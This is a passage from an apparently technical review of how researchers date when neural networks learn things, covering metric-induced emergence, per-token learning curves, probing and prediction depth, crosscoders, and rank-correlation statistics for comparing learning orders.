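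Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that small test sets contribute to the illusion. A test with 100 questions can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. With more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model was better than chance at both tasks. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. When they rescored some of the multiple-choice tasks for LaMDA, a Google model family, with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so it registers progress long before the right option has the highest probability.

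Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, but the arithmetic also applies to checkpoints from one run. Billa recorded accuracy and log-probability, the logarithm of the probability of the correct tokens, at up to 256 checkpoints per network. Log-probability reached the midpoint between its first and last values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. The table gives typical accuracy on the harder tasks at several points along the way.

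| Share of the log-probability gain completed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0–10% | 0–15% | 30–65% | 50–90% |

Billa dates learning by accuracy because a network that is wrong at least 85% of the time can't do the task in any ordinary sense. This is a reasonable choice for measuring capability. A smooth measure doesn't automatically give a better learning time, since the midpoint of log-probability mostly marks when the network stops giving the right tokens extremely low probabilities. The choice of measure can also change a scientific conclusion. In networks with 85 million weights, a certain internal change came before learning in 89% of the harder tasks when learning was dated by accuracy, but in only 22% when it was dated by the log-probability midpoint.

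Aoyama and colleagues observed a milder version of the same effect. They gave models random sequences that repeated, and measured accuracy (how often the model ranked the correct next token first) and the correct token's average rank among all 50,257 tokens. Accuracy improved slightly later than rank, because moving the correct token from last place to second doesn't raise accuracy.

### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

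The choice of scoring rule doesn't explain every sudden change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved checkpoints on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct option or the Brier score, performance began to improve only once the model's pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The horizontal axis is loss, however, not time. Loss falls more slowly as training continues, so a sharp bend at a certain loss may be spread over many training steps.

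*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that some tasks whose final performance jumped with model size improved gradually during training, with a lot of fluctuation. A jump in performance between a small model and a large one is therefore not evidence that the large model learned the task suddenly.

Some changes are abrupt in training time too. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several graded properties of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same moment. None of these properties has a threshold that could create a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes cases in which runs with different seeds fall into two groups, those with an ability and those without it. Averaging over such runs would produce a gradual curve that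 fits neither group. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that which of the others reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms is still an open question.

### Learning times for a million tokens

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) applied the halfway rule to individual tokens in context rather than to averages for whole words. They trained five models with 124 million weights each on web text, using different seeds and data orders, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. At every checkpoint, they measured the surprisal of the same one million tokens from held-out text.

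Curves for single tokens are much less regular than those for averaged words, with peaks as well as dips, so an S-shaped curve would often fit badly. Chang and colleagues instead fitted a generalized additive model, a flexible smooth curve made of 25 pieces. They define a token's learning time as the logarithm of the training step at which this curve first passes halfway from the surprisal of a random guess to the curve's own minimum.

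When a token's surprisal has fallen halfway to its final value, its probability can still be very low. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random guess has a surprisal of 15.6 bits. If the model eventually predicts a token with near certainty, the token's surprisal ends near 0 and the halfway point is 7.8 bits, a probability of about 1 in 220. If the surprisal ends at 4 bits, the token counts as learned when its probability reaches about 1 in 900, even though the model would almost never produce it.

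The rule also assigns early learning times to some tokens that the model never learned. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were in both the earliest 1% by learning time and the 1% least predictable from the four tokens before them. For 96% of these, surprisal never improved on a random guess by more than 5%. The lowest point of the curve was in a tiny early dip, so the halfway mark was in that dip too. Requiring a minimum improvement would exclude these cases.

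Despite such errors, the five runs gave similar results. Learning times had an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of runs, although some of this agreement comes from common tokens being learned early in every run. For a typical token, the curve from one run was closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of the curves for other tokens.

Chang and colleagues also measured forgetting by adding up all the rises in a token's smoothed surprisal curve. If surprisal falls from 15.6 to 6 bits, climbs back to 9 and then falls to 4, the forgetting score is 3 bits. This rise doesn't affect the learning time, because the curve had already passed the halfway point of 9.8 bits. Forgetting scores had a correlation of 0.79 between runs, and scores for fluctuation in the last quarter of training had a correlation of 0.65. Tokens that ended with high surprisal tended to have more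 forgetting (a correlation of 0.62). Learning time was only weakly related to forgetting (0.14), so an early learning time is little help in predicting whether a model will keep what it learned.

Some of the setbacks were large but temporary. Of 269 tokens with very high forgetting scores but very low final surprisal, 92% had a sudden rise in surprisal of more than 2.5 bits that later reversed. Many sudden changes also occurred in all five runs, even though each run saw the data in a different order. Chang and colleagues infer that the particular text in a batch did not cause these changes, and that some things become learnable only after the model has learned others. The first conclusion is well supported, but testing the second would require an experiment that blocks the earlier learning. Chang and colleagues also warn that forgetting in this sense isn't always a loss of quality. A model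 may lower the probability of the token that actually came next because it has learned that other continuations are more likely.

### Transitions that the average loss conceals

A smooth overall loss curve can hide sudden drops on individual tokens, just as a smooth accuracy curve can hide sudden gains on single questions. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to find these drops without deciding in advance which skills to look for (*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*).

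Researchers first grouped tokens whose losses fell at the same times. They tested this on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, measuring the loss on 5,000 output digits every 20 steps. The grouping separated the digits by position, since the network learned the thousands digit, for example, on a different schedule from the others. It didn't separate out the digits that required carrying a 1 from one column to the next. Even in the group with the most carries, only 51% of the digits involved one.

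A single digit may depend on several skills, such as handling its position and carrying, so its loss can mix several transitions. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split the loss further with a method they call POLCA. At each interval, the weights move some distance in each of many directions, and POLCA estimates how much each movement changed the loss on one example:

change in loss ≈ the sum, over all directions, of (slope of the loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction)

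The full method adds a correction for curvature. It uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply at various points in training, 50 in all for the addition task. For each direction, it sums the estimated changes over time to give every token a separate trajectory, then groups tokens with similar trajectories.

With POLCA, the best group was 97% carries. The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, which makes a new grouping for every direction and so has many more chances to find a good one. But a group in the second direction alone had 90% carries, so luck probably doesn't explain the result. Learning to carry produced a sharp change in this direction that was hard to see in the total loss on the same tokens.

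The researchers then applied POLCA to a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Of 26 directions that reduced the loss overall, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This result is less convincing than the addition result, because one describable group per direction is a fairly weak requirement and the final descriptions involved human judgement.

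The timing rule in this work needs care as well. Kangaslahti and colleagues place a breakthrough where the curve f bends most sharply, at the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

They call a breakthrough hidden if its average time within a group falls after the overall loss flattens, which happened at step 1,000 in the addition task. By this standard, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had hidden breakthroughs, compared with none of the groups based on total loss. But every curve has a sharpest bend, even one that contains only noise. When the loss drops suddenly, the formula as written also marks the end of the drop rather than the beginning.

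## Can the inside of the network show when something was learned?

Loss and accuracy measure only a network's output. Inside the network, data passes through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on one layer's activations to test what information can be read from them. Probes can show where information is located in a finished network, and repeating the measurement at successive checkpoints during training can show when it appeared.

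### Where in the network an answer settles

Baldock and colleagues introduced prediction depth, which measures how many layers a network needs before its answer to one example stops changing. They first run the training images through the trained network and store the activations at each chosen layer. Then they run the image of interest and, at one layer, find the 30 training images whose activations are closest to its own. The most common label among these neighbours is the layer's answer, so 14 frogs, 9 cats and 7 trucks give "frog". They repeat this at every chosen layer, from the raw input (layer 0) to the output (layer L), which gives a series of answers c₀, c₁, …, c_L. If ŷ is the network's own final answer, then

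prediction depth = the smallest l for which c_l, c_l₊₁, …, c_L all equal ŷ

The formula is the same as the one for stable-correct time, except that it uses layers instead of checkpoints and the network's final answer instead of the true label. The example below uses three hypothetical photographs of frogs and a network with seven layers.

| Photograph | Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Final answer | Depth |
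|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | frog | frog | frog | frog | frog | frog | frog | frog | frog | 0 |
| B | cat | frog | cat | cat | frog | frog | frog | frog | frog | 4 |
| C | frog | frog | frog | frog | truck | frog | truck | truck | truck | 6 |

The vote among B's neighbours is "frog" at layer 1 but changes after that, so B's depth is 4. The network gets C wrong. The vote for C is correct at most of the earlier layers but settles on the wrong answer at layer 6, so C's depth is 6.

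Prediction depth measures where in a trained network an answer settles. Researchers can calculate it from a single checkpoint, without any record of the training run. The definition allows an answer to settle at layer 1 even if the network learned it only in the last epoch, so only experiments can show whether depth is linked to learning time.

### Depth and learning time in 3,000 classifiers

Baldock and colleagues trained three kinds of network on four collections of images. ResNet18 and VGG16 are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The third is fully connected, with seven hidden layers. The collections were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but with 100 classes), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). For each of the 12 combinations, the researchers trained 250 networks, each on a different random 90% of the images. On average, each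 image was used to train 225 of these networks and held out from the other 25.

Baldock and colleagues report the following linear correlations between prediction depth and iteration learned (when the network's answer stops changing) for VGG16 on held-out images.

| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The relation was also positive for the other architectures and for training images. But a correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variation in learning time unexplained, and one of 0.83 leaves nearly a third. The coefficients appear with a plot of the average learning time at each depth. If they were computed from those averages, they overstate how well depth predicts the learning time of a single image.

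The correlation may arise because layers near the input settle earlier in training, as other researchers had reported. The network could then reach its final answer early in training for images that need only those layers. Alternatively, both measures may reflect how typical an image is. A frog image that resembles many others will have frogs as neighbours even in early layers, and the network will have many similar examples to learn from. The correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

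The two measures also behaved alike when Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels. During training, the network predicted a mislabelled image's original class before it learned the random label. The layers of the trained network followed the same order, with the original class predicted in earlier layers and the random label in later ones.

An image's prediction depth was similar across random seeds and architectures. Depths from VGG16 agreed better with those from ResNet18 than with those from the fully connected network, probably because VGG16 and ResNet18 are both convolutional. When comparing architectures, Baldock and colleagues averaged each image's depth over many networks. This removes much of the variation between seeds, so depths from two single networks would agree less well.

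A single network also gives only a coarse ranking. ResNet18 has 11 possible depths, so if the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 were spread evenly, more than 4,500 would tie at each one. On Fashion MNIST, depth can't rank the great majority of images against each other. They all have a depth of 0, because their neighbours by raw pixels already agree with the network's final answer.

In a separate experiment, Baldock and colleagues trained 25 ResNet18 networks on each full training set. A test image's depth in one network predicted how often the other 24 agreed with each other about the image. Answers that settled in early layers were also more likely to be correct.

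Prediction depth depends on the training method as well as the image, so the same images can become deeper when the method changes. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 in two ways to tell horses from deer, once with the usual method and once with very small updates and a loss that drops to zero when an answer is right. With the second method, images of the same class came together only in the last layers, and probes in earlier layers did little better than probes in an untrained network. Accuracy also fell from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the change affected more than depth.

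### One image, two depths

An image's depth can differ between networks that trained on it and networks that did not. Baldock and colleagues illustrate this with bird pictures from CIFAR-10.

| | Shallow as a training image | Deep as a training image |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow as a held-out image | Small garden birds | Birds flying against a blue sky |
| Deep as a held-out image | Ostriches | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

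A network trained without a particular picture of a flying bird classifies it as "airplane" in its early layers, so the picture's depth is low even though the answer is wrong. If the picture is in the training data with the label "bird", the network has to group it with pictures that look quite different, and it reaches "bird" only in late layers. A ranking by depth would therefore put this picture among the easiest if it was held out and among the hardest if it was used for training.

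The two depths were usually similar for images that most networks classified correctly when held out. The large differences were among images that most networks got wrong. A study that reports depth, or correlates it with learning time, should therefore specify which set the images belong to, especially if the network makes many errors.

### How the probe affects depth

Baldock and colleagues also tried logistic regression, a linear probe that gives every activation its own adjustable weight and draws boundaries between the classes. It separated the entire CIFAR-10 training set by class after VGG16's first convolution. If they had used this probe with the same definition, nearly every training image would have counted as shallow.

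Logistic regression needs only some boundary that separates the classes, and with so many weights it can find one while frogs and trucks are still thoroughly mixed. A nearest-neighbour probe has no weights to fit and succeeds only when images of the same class are close together. Baldock and colleagues chose it because its accuracy stays lower until the classes have fully clustered, so there are still differences between layers to measure. The choice is sensible, but it means that "the layer where the answer settles" is the layer where the image joins a cluster. A later layer could, in principle, use a boundary that the nearest-neighbour probe can't detect.

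The result also depends on the rule for "settled". *When Do Models Actually Decide?* (2026) fits linear probes at 12 points, numbered 0 to 11, in three ResNets trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Its "decision layer" is the first point where the probe's answer stays the same for the next k points. Unlike prediction depth, this rule doesn't require the answer to match the final one, and the answer can change again after those k points. The results for ResNet-50 follow.

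| Required streak (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average decision layer | 2.86 | 5.51 | 7.84 | 9.10 |
| Images with no such streak | 0.5% | 17.6% | 63.0% | 79.0% |

Images without a streak get the value 11, which accounts for much of the increase in the average.

Early streaks were almost always wrong. With k = 2, the answer was wrong for 97.7% of the images with a decision layer of 0, compared with 7.2% of those with a decision layer of 9. Stopping the network at the decision layer would have reduced its accuracy from 76% to 35%. Early errors are expected because the first probe has only 64 numbers per image to distinguish 1,000 classes. On average, an image's probes first matched the last one around point 9. The answer can therefore stay the same across early layers because their probes make the same mistake, which is a good reason to require agreement all the way to the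 output.

### Probes at successive checkpoints

To find when a network learned something, researchers fit a new probe at each checkpoint and check when its accuracy crosses a threshold. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa for one million steps. RoBERTa is a 2019 language model with 125 million weights that fills in missing words. They saved about 62 checkpoints, mostly 20,000 steps apart, and ran five groups of tests on them.

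Only one group used fitted probes, which were linear classifiers that read grammatical information, such as a word's part of speech, from a weighted sum of all the layers. The other groups, which the paper calls behavioural probes, used the model's own predictions. For example, they tested whether the model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, or could fill in the city where Barack Obama was born. The learning time was when a score reached 97% of the best score in the run.

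| Knowledge | Method | Share of training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech and sentence structure | Linear probes | 20% |
| Grammatical versus ungrammatical sentences | Model's own predictions | 36% |
| Facts and common sense | Model's own predictions | Over half for most tests |
| Reasoning | Model's own predictions | Many tests not learned |

RoBERTa therefore learned grammar before facts and common sense. Grammar also came first in the tests that involved no fitting, so the fitted probes can't be the only cause of this order.

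The threshold makes some of the times hard to compare. The grammar tests ask the model to choose between two sentences, so guessing gives 50%. If the model's best score is 80%, then 97% of that is 77.6%, which is 92% of the way from guessing to its best. On a factual test where scores start near zero, the model has to get about 97% of the way. This slightly favours an early date for grammar, but it can't explain the whole difference, since the common-sense tests also compare sentences and the model reached the threshold late on most of them.

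The rule fails completely on one of the reasoning tests, which asks the model to fill in the blank in sentences such as "a chicken [blank] has horns" with a word like "never". RoBERTa did best on this test before any training, so by this rule the skill's learning time would be zero.

Liu, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with encyclopedia articles, news and stories, and with different amounts of text. The broad order stayed the same, although the speed and final scores changed. Each collection had only one run, so we can't tell from this study how much the learning times vary with the random seed.

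The type of probe matters as much here as it does for prediction depth. In a pilot study, Liu, Wang and colleagues replaced the linear probes with small neural networks. Even on a RoBERTa with random weights, these scored much higher than the linear probes, and in some cases almost as high as they did on their best checkpoint. Such a probe would therefore make the model seem to have learned grammar before training began.

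### Did the network learn the task, or did the probe?

A probe can reach high accuracy on an untrained model because even a random network gives different words different activations. Those differences are enough for the probe to learn from its own labelled examples that the activations for "walk" go with the label "verb".

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn in this way. Earlier researchers had likened probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials. Their control task replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one in two steps. It first gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, then relabels the text so that each occurrence of a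 word has the label assigned to it. "Walk" might become an adjective everywhere. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label belongs to which word. The score of interest is the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech. Low selectivity doesn't prove that a network lacks the information. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the result doesn't show whether the probe relied on irrelevant features.

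Selectivity and accuracy can give different learning times. In this invented example, researchers fit the same kind of probe at four checkpoints and get these results.

| Checkpoint | 0 (untrained) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on parts of speech | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy on the control task | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Selectivity | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

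With an accuracy threshold of 0.8, the skill would count as learned before any training, which is absurd. A selectivity threshold of 0.25 puts the learning at checkpoint 3, which is also questionable because accuracy on parts of speech didn't change between checkpoints 2 and 3. Selectivity rose only because individual words became harder to identify from the activations. Researchers who use selectivity over training should therefore report both accuracies.

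Another objection, from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, is that the control task doesn't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for any new word. The real task also requires context, so subtracting one accuracy from the other compares two different kinds of problem.

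*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. The paper's method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This small gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the same paper had shown the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. The control label depends only on which word is present, so a probe can predict the label from activations that identify the word.

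Another remedy is to measure description length, which accounts for how difficult the labels are for a probe to predict. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) traces this idea to Voita and Titov (2020). Description length is the number of bits needed to send someone the correct labels for a set of words when that person already has the activations. The more easily a probe can predict the labels, the fewer bits are needed. One way to calculate this number is to send the labels in blocks, encoding each block with a probe fitted to all the previous blocks. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

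Suppose there are 1,000 words and four equally common labels. Without a probe, each label takes 2 bits to encode, for a total of 2,000 bits. The table gives the average number of bits per label at two invented checkpoints.

| Labels sent | First 100 | Next 100 | Next 200 | Last 600 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 840 bits |
| Late checkpoint | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 610 bits |

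By the last block, the two probes predict equally well, so their final performance wouldn't distinguish the checkpoints. But the probe at the late checkpoint needed far fewer examples to reach that performance, which lowers its total description length. Description length therefore shows improvement after accuracy has stopped rising. It doesn't determine when something was learned by itself, because researchers still have to choose how short the description must be to count as learned.

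These measures assume that what matters is how easily information can be read from the activations. Liu, Wang and colleagues defend this view against an argument from information theory, which they attribute to Pimentel and colleagues. A network computes its activations from the sentence by a fixed procedure, so the activations can't contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. Training therefore adds no such information, but it changes how accessible the information is. The date a probe gives is when the information became accessible to that kind of probe.

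### Readable information and used information

Even the date from a selective probe may not be when the network began to use the information. Baldock and colleagues studied images that, like the ostriches, were deep when held out but shallow in training. For the 100 most extreme cases in CIFAR-10, ResNet18's final answers were 25% correct, but a nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 was 98% correct. The right class was readable in the middle of the network, but the later layers led to a different answer. The 98% is not a realistic estimate of how much such a probe could improve a classifier, because selecting these images required networks trained on them with their labels.

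Similarly, the bilingual language model stopped producing French before its representation of French decayed, so a probe would have detected the loss later than a test of the output did.

Ravichander and colleagues and Elazar and colleagues both asked in 2021 whether a model uses the information a probe can read, according to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Researchers can investigate this by changing the activations and observing the output. For example, if a probe can read whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, they can remove that information from the activations and test whether the model still chooses "is" or "are" correctly. If removal has no effect at step 1,000 but causes errors at step 5,000, the information was readable by step 1,000 and used by step 5,000. They also need to remove something unrelated of similar size for comparison, because any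 disturbance might cause errors.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* takes a related precaution with probes that involve very little fitting, comparing their results with two controls, one with shuffled labels and one with random directions. Each probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, and new prompts are scored along it. The controls differed more in spread than in average, so a score that stood out clearly against one could be unremarkable against the other. If the spread also changes during training, a fixed threshold will be easier to reach by chance at some checkpoints than at others.

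### Tracking features across checkpoints

A crosscoder finds patterns in the activations of several checkpoints at once, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they do with probes. It represents the activations for each piece of text using a few features from a list shared across checkpoints, and it learns how each feature appears at each checkpoint. If a feature contributes nothing at an early checkpoint but a lot at a later one, it probably emerged in between. As with POLCA, which splits the loss, researchers find changes first and interpret them afterwards.

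*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints. One comparison covers a Pythia model with one billion weights after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. The study estimates how much each feature affects the model's performance at each checkpoint, then expresses the three effects as shares of their total. For a feature that responds to the letters "-ans", as in "vans", the share fell from 0.53 at the first checkpoint to 0.33 at the second and 0.15 at the third.

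According to the study, features that detect particular tokens give way to more abstract ones, such as a feature for nouns formed from verbs ("arrival" from "arrive"). Some of this change happened after accuracy had levelled off, so a learning time based on accuracy would miss it. However, the description depends on how people interpret the features, and some had no clear interpretation. The shares also have the same limitation as relative thresholds, because a feature with a tiny effect can have the same shares as an important one.

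Three checkpoints also give very rough dates. Almost 99% of the training up to the last checkpoint, at 286 billion tokens, comes after the one at 4 billion, so a feature that first appears at the last checkpoint could have emerged at almost any time. Comparing distant checkpoints also makes the crosscoder less accurate. When the study replaced the real activations with reconstructed ones, the model's loss usually rose by less than 0.2, but it rose by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart, which reduces the typical probability of the right token by about 30%. More features also never activated in these comparisons. The crosscoder may therefore have failed to capture a feature that seems to be missing from a checkpoint.

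## How is agreement between two learning orders measured?

A learning order ranks items by learning time, from earliest to latest. To compare the learning orders of two networks, or those produced by two definitions of learning, researchers need a measure of how well two rankings agree. Several such measures are in use, and they can give quite different impressions of the same data.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b

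Spearman's rho is the ordinary linear correlation, calculated from ranks instead of raw values. If there are n items, no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between item i's two ranks, then

rho = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Items that tie share the average of the ranks they occupy, and the researcher then calculates the linear correlation of the ranks directly.

Kendall's tau-b looks at pairs of items. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item first and discordant if they put different items first. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs in all, of which T₁ tie in the first ranking and T₂ in the second,

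tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Both statistics range from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Here are the ranks of the six invented items P to U under the first-correct and stable-correct rules. U has no stable-correct time, so it ranks last under that rule.

| Item | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by first-correct time | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
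| Rank by stable-correct time | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Rho, the linear correlation between these two rows, is 0.64. Of the 15 pairs, 11 are concordant, three are discordant (Q with R, Q with S, and S with T), and P and Q tie in the first ranking. Tau-b is therefore 8/√(14 × 15), or 0.55. Both rankings describe the same run of the same network, so the disagreement comes entirely from their different definitions of learning.

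Rho squares the differences in rank, so it penalises one large displacement more than many small ones. Tau-b gives every reversed pair the same weight. Suppose two networks learn ten items in the same order, except that the first and last items trade places. Rho is then 0.02 and tau-b is 0.24. If the first item instead trades places with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, rho is 0.94 and tau-b is 0.78. Rho suits a researcher who cares about the broad sequence. Tau-b is better for finding out how often two items come in the same order in both networks. Without ties, a tau-b of 0.78 means that 89% of pairs do.

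Kendall's tau-b is usually closer to zero than Spearman's rho for the same data, so a tau-b of 0.6 in one study may indicate as much agreement as a rho of 0.8 in another.

Neither statistic changes if the researcher rescales training time in the same way for all items, for example by replacing steps with tokens or with the logarithm of steps. Two networks can have a rho of 1 even if one learns everything at half the speed of the other. However, counting exposures to each item instead can change the ranks.

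### Ties and never-learned items

Two items tie when the network meets the rule for both at the same checkpoint. Many ties are unavoidable with 91 skills and about 20 checkpoints per model, as in the study by Liu, Sun and colleagues.

Widely spaced checkpoints can make agreement look weaker than it is. Suppose two networks learn 100 items in exactly the same order. A researcher records the exact step at which the first network learns each item but has only five checkpoints for the second, with 20 items newly learned at each. Rho can then be at most 0.98, and tau-b at most 0.90.

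Ties can also hide disagreement. If both networks have only those five checkpoints and are recorded as learning the same 20 items at each, rho and tau-b are both 1, even if the networks learned the items within each group in opposite orders. Breaking ties by position in a file can be worse, because using the same file for both networks creates agreement unrelated to learning.

Never-learned items are harder to handle because their learning times are unknown. One option is to drop them. Dropping U from the six items lowers rho from 0.64 to 0.36 and tau-b from 0.55 to 0.32, because U was last in both rankings and so formed a concordant pair with each of the other five items.

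Dropping items can also raise measured agreement. Suppose two networks learn nine items in the same order, but the first network learns a tenth item before all the others and the second never learns it. Dropping the tenth item gives a rho of 1, while ranking it last for the second network gives 0.45. Dropping also leaves only the items that both networks learned, so the result doesn't measure agreement on harder items.

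Ranking never-learned items last keeps them in the comparison but treats them all as equally late. An item that the network would have learned a few steps after training ended gets the same rank as one it could never learn. If two networks fail on the same items, this raises their measured agreement, even though neither network learned those items.

A third option is to treat the times as censored, the term in medical statistics for an event that had not happened when observation ended. The researcher then uses only pairs whose order is known. A learned item came before a never-learned one, but the order of two never-learned items is unknown, so the researcher leaves that pair out. Dividing C − D by C + D gives Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which is 8/14, or 0.57, for the six items. If many items are never learned, however, most of the remaining pairs contain one learned and one never-learned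 item. The two items in such a pair tend to differ widely in difficulty, so the two orders are likely to agree on them, which raises gamma.

Censoring also fits the first-correct rule better than the stable-correct rule. An item's first-correct time is fixed once it occurs, so a never-learned item must come after every learned one. But continued training can change stable-correct times, so the order of a learned and a never-learned item is only provisional under that rule.

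### Overlap of the earliest items

Researchers who care mainly about what networks learn first can compare the earliest k items in each ranking:

overlap = (number of items among the earliest k in both rankings) / k

For the six items and k = 3, the first-correct rule selects P, Q and R, and the stable-correct rule selects P, R and S. The overlap is 2/3. This number is hard to interpret by itself because two random selections of three items out of six would overlap by half on average. In general, the overlap expected by chance is k/n, so it reaches 1 when k includes every item. Rescaling the overlap so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 gives

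corrected overlap = (overlap − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

which is 0.33 here. Overlap avoids the problem of never-learned items as long as both networks learn at least k items. It ignores the order within the earliest k, and the result may change with k, so it is better to report several values.

Rho and tau-b average 0 for unrelated orders, but chance alone can produce values far from 0 when there are few items. Randomly shuffling six items gives a rho of 0.64 or more about one time in ten. With 91 items and no ties, 95% of shuffles give a rho between roughly −0.21 and 0.21. With 50,000 images, that range narrows to about ±0.01, so even a very small correlation will be statistically significant, which shows only that the two orders are not completely unrelated.

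### Noise and averaging

The order in which a network learns items depends partly on the random seed. We can treat each item's learning time as a part shared by all runs that differ only in seed, plus noise that varies from run to run. The reliability of the order is the share of the variation between items that comes from the shared part, which is also the expected correlation between two such runs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates reliability for networks that judge whether images look authentic, by training ten copies of each architecture and averaging the correlations between all 45 pairs.

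Noise makes two orders look less alike than they are. Charles Spearman described the effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first order × reliability of the second)

If two architectures have identical underlying orders but each measured order has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.6. If the true correlation is 0.8, the observed one will be about 0.48. An observed correlation of 0.5 between architectures can therefore come from either strong agreement with noisy measurements or moderate agreement with precise ones. The formula is exact for linear correlations with independent errors and approximate for rank correlations.

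Researchers can also rearrange the formula and divide by the square root to estimate the true correlation, but this is risky when the reliabilities are uncertain. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tried it on two difficulty scores for CIFAR-100 images. One score measures the size of the network's error early in training, and the other measures how much the probability of the right label fluctuates between epochs. They averaged each score over two seeds and correlated the two scores separately within each class of about 500 images. In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below -1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, so the division produced very large values, up to about 24,000 in size.

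Li and Ni prove that using separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities doesn't solve this problem. They recommend correcting the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals to make overcorrection less likely. With all 50,000 training images, where reliability is much easier to estimate, this method raised a correlation from 0.64 to 0.88.

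The two scores in that last calculation came from different seeds because, when both came from the same run, their errors had a correlation of 0.28, which made the scores look more closely related than they were. The same problem affects any comparison of two learning-time rules within one run. If a network happens to get a picture right unusually early, that picture's first-correct and stable-correct times may both be early.

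The other way to deal with noise is to average learning times over several runs. If the shared part accounts for 60% of the variation in one run and noise for 40%, averaging 20 runs leaves the shared part at 60 but reduces the noise from 40 to 2. The reliability of the average is 60/62, or 0.97. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, where r is the reliability of one run and K the number of runs:

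reliability of the average = Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

| Runs averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability if one run has 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Reliability if one run has 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Averages can therefore agree closely even if single runs do not. If single-run reliability is 0.6 and learning times are normally distributed, two single runs put about 70% of item pairs in the same order, and two averages of 20 runs each put about 92% in the same order. The 70% figure is the one to expect when comparing a newly trained network with another single run.

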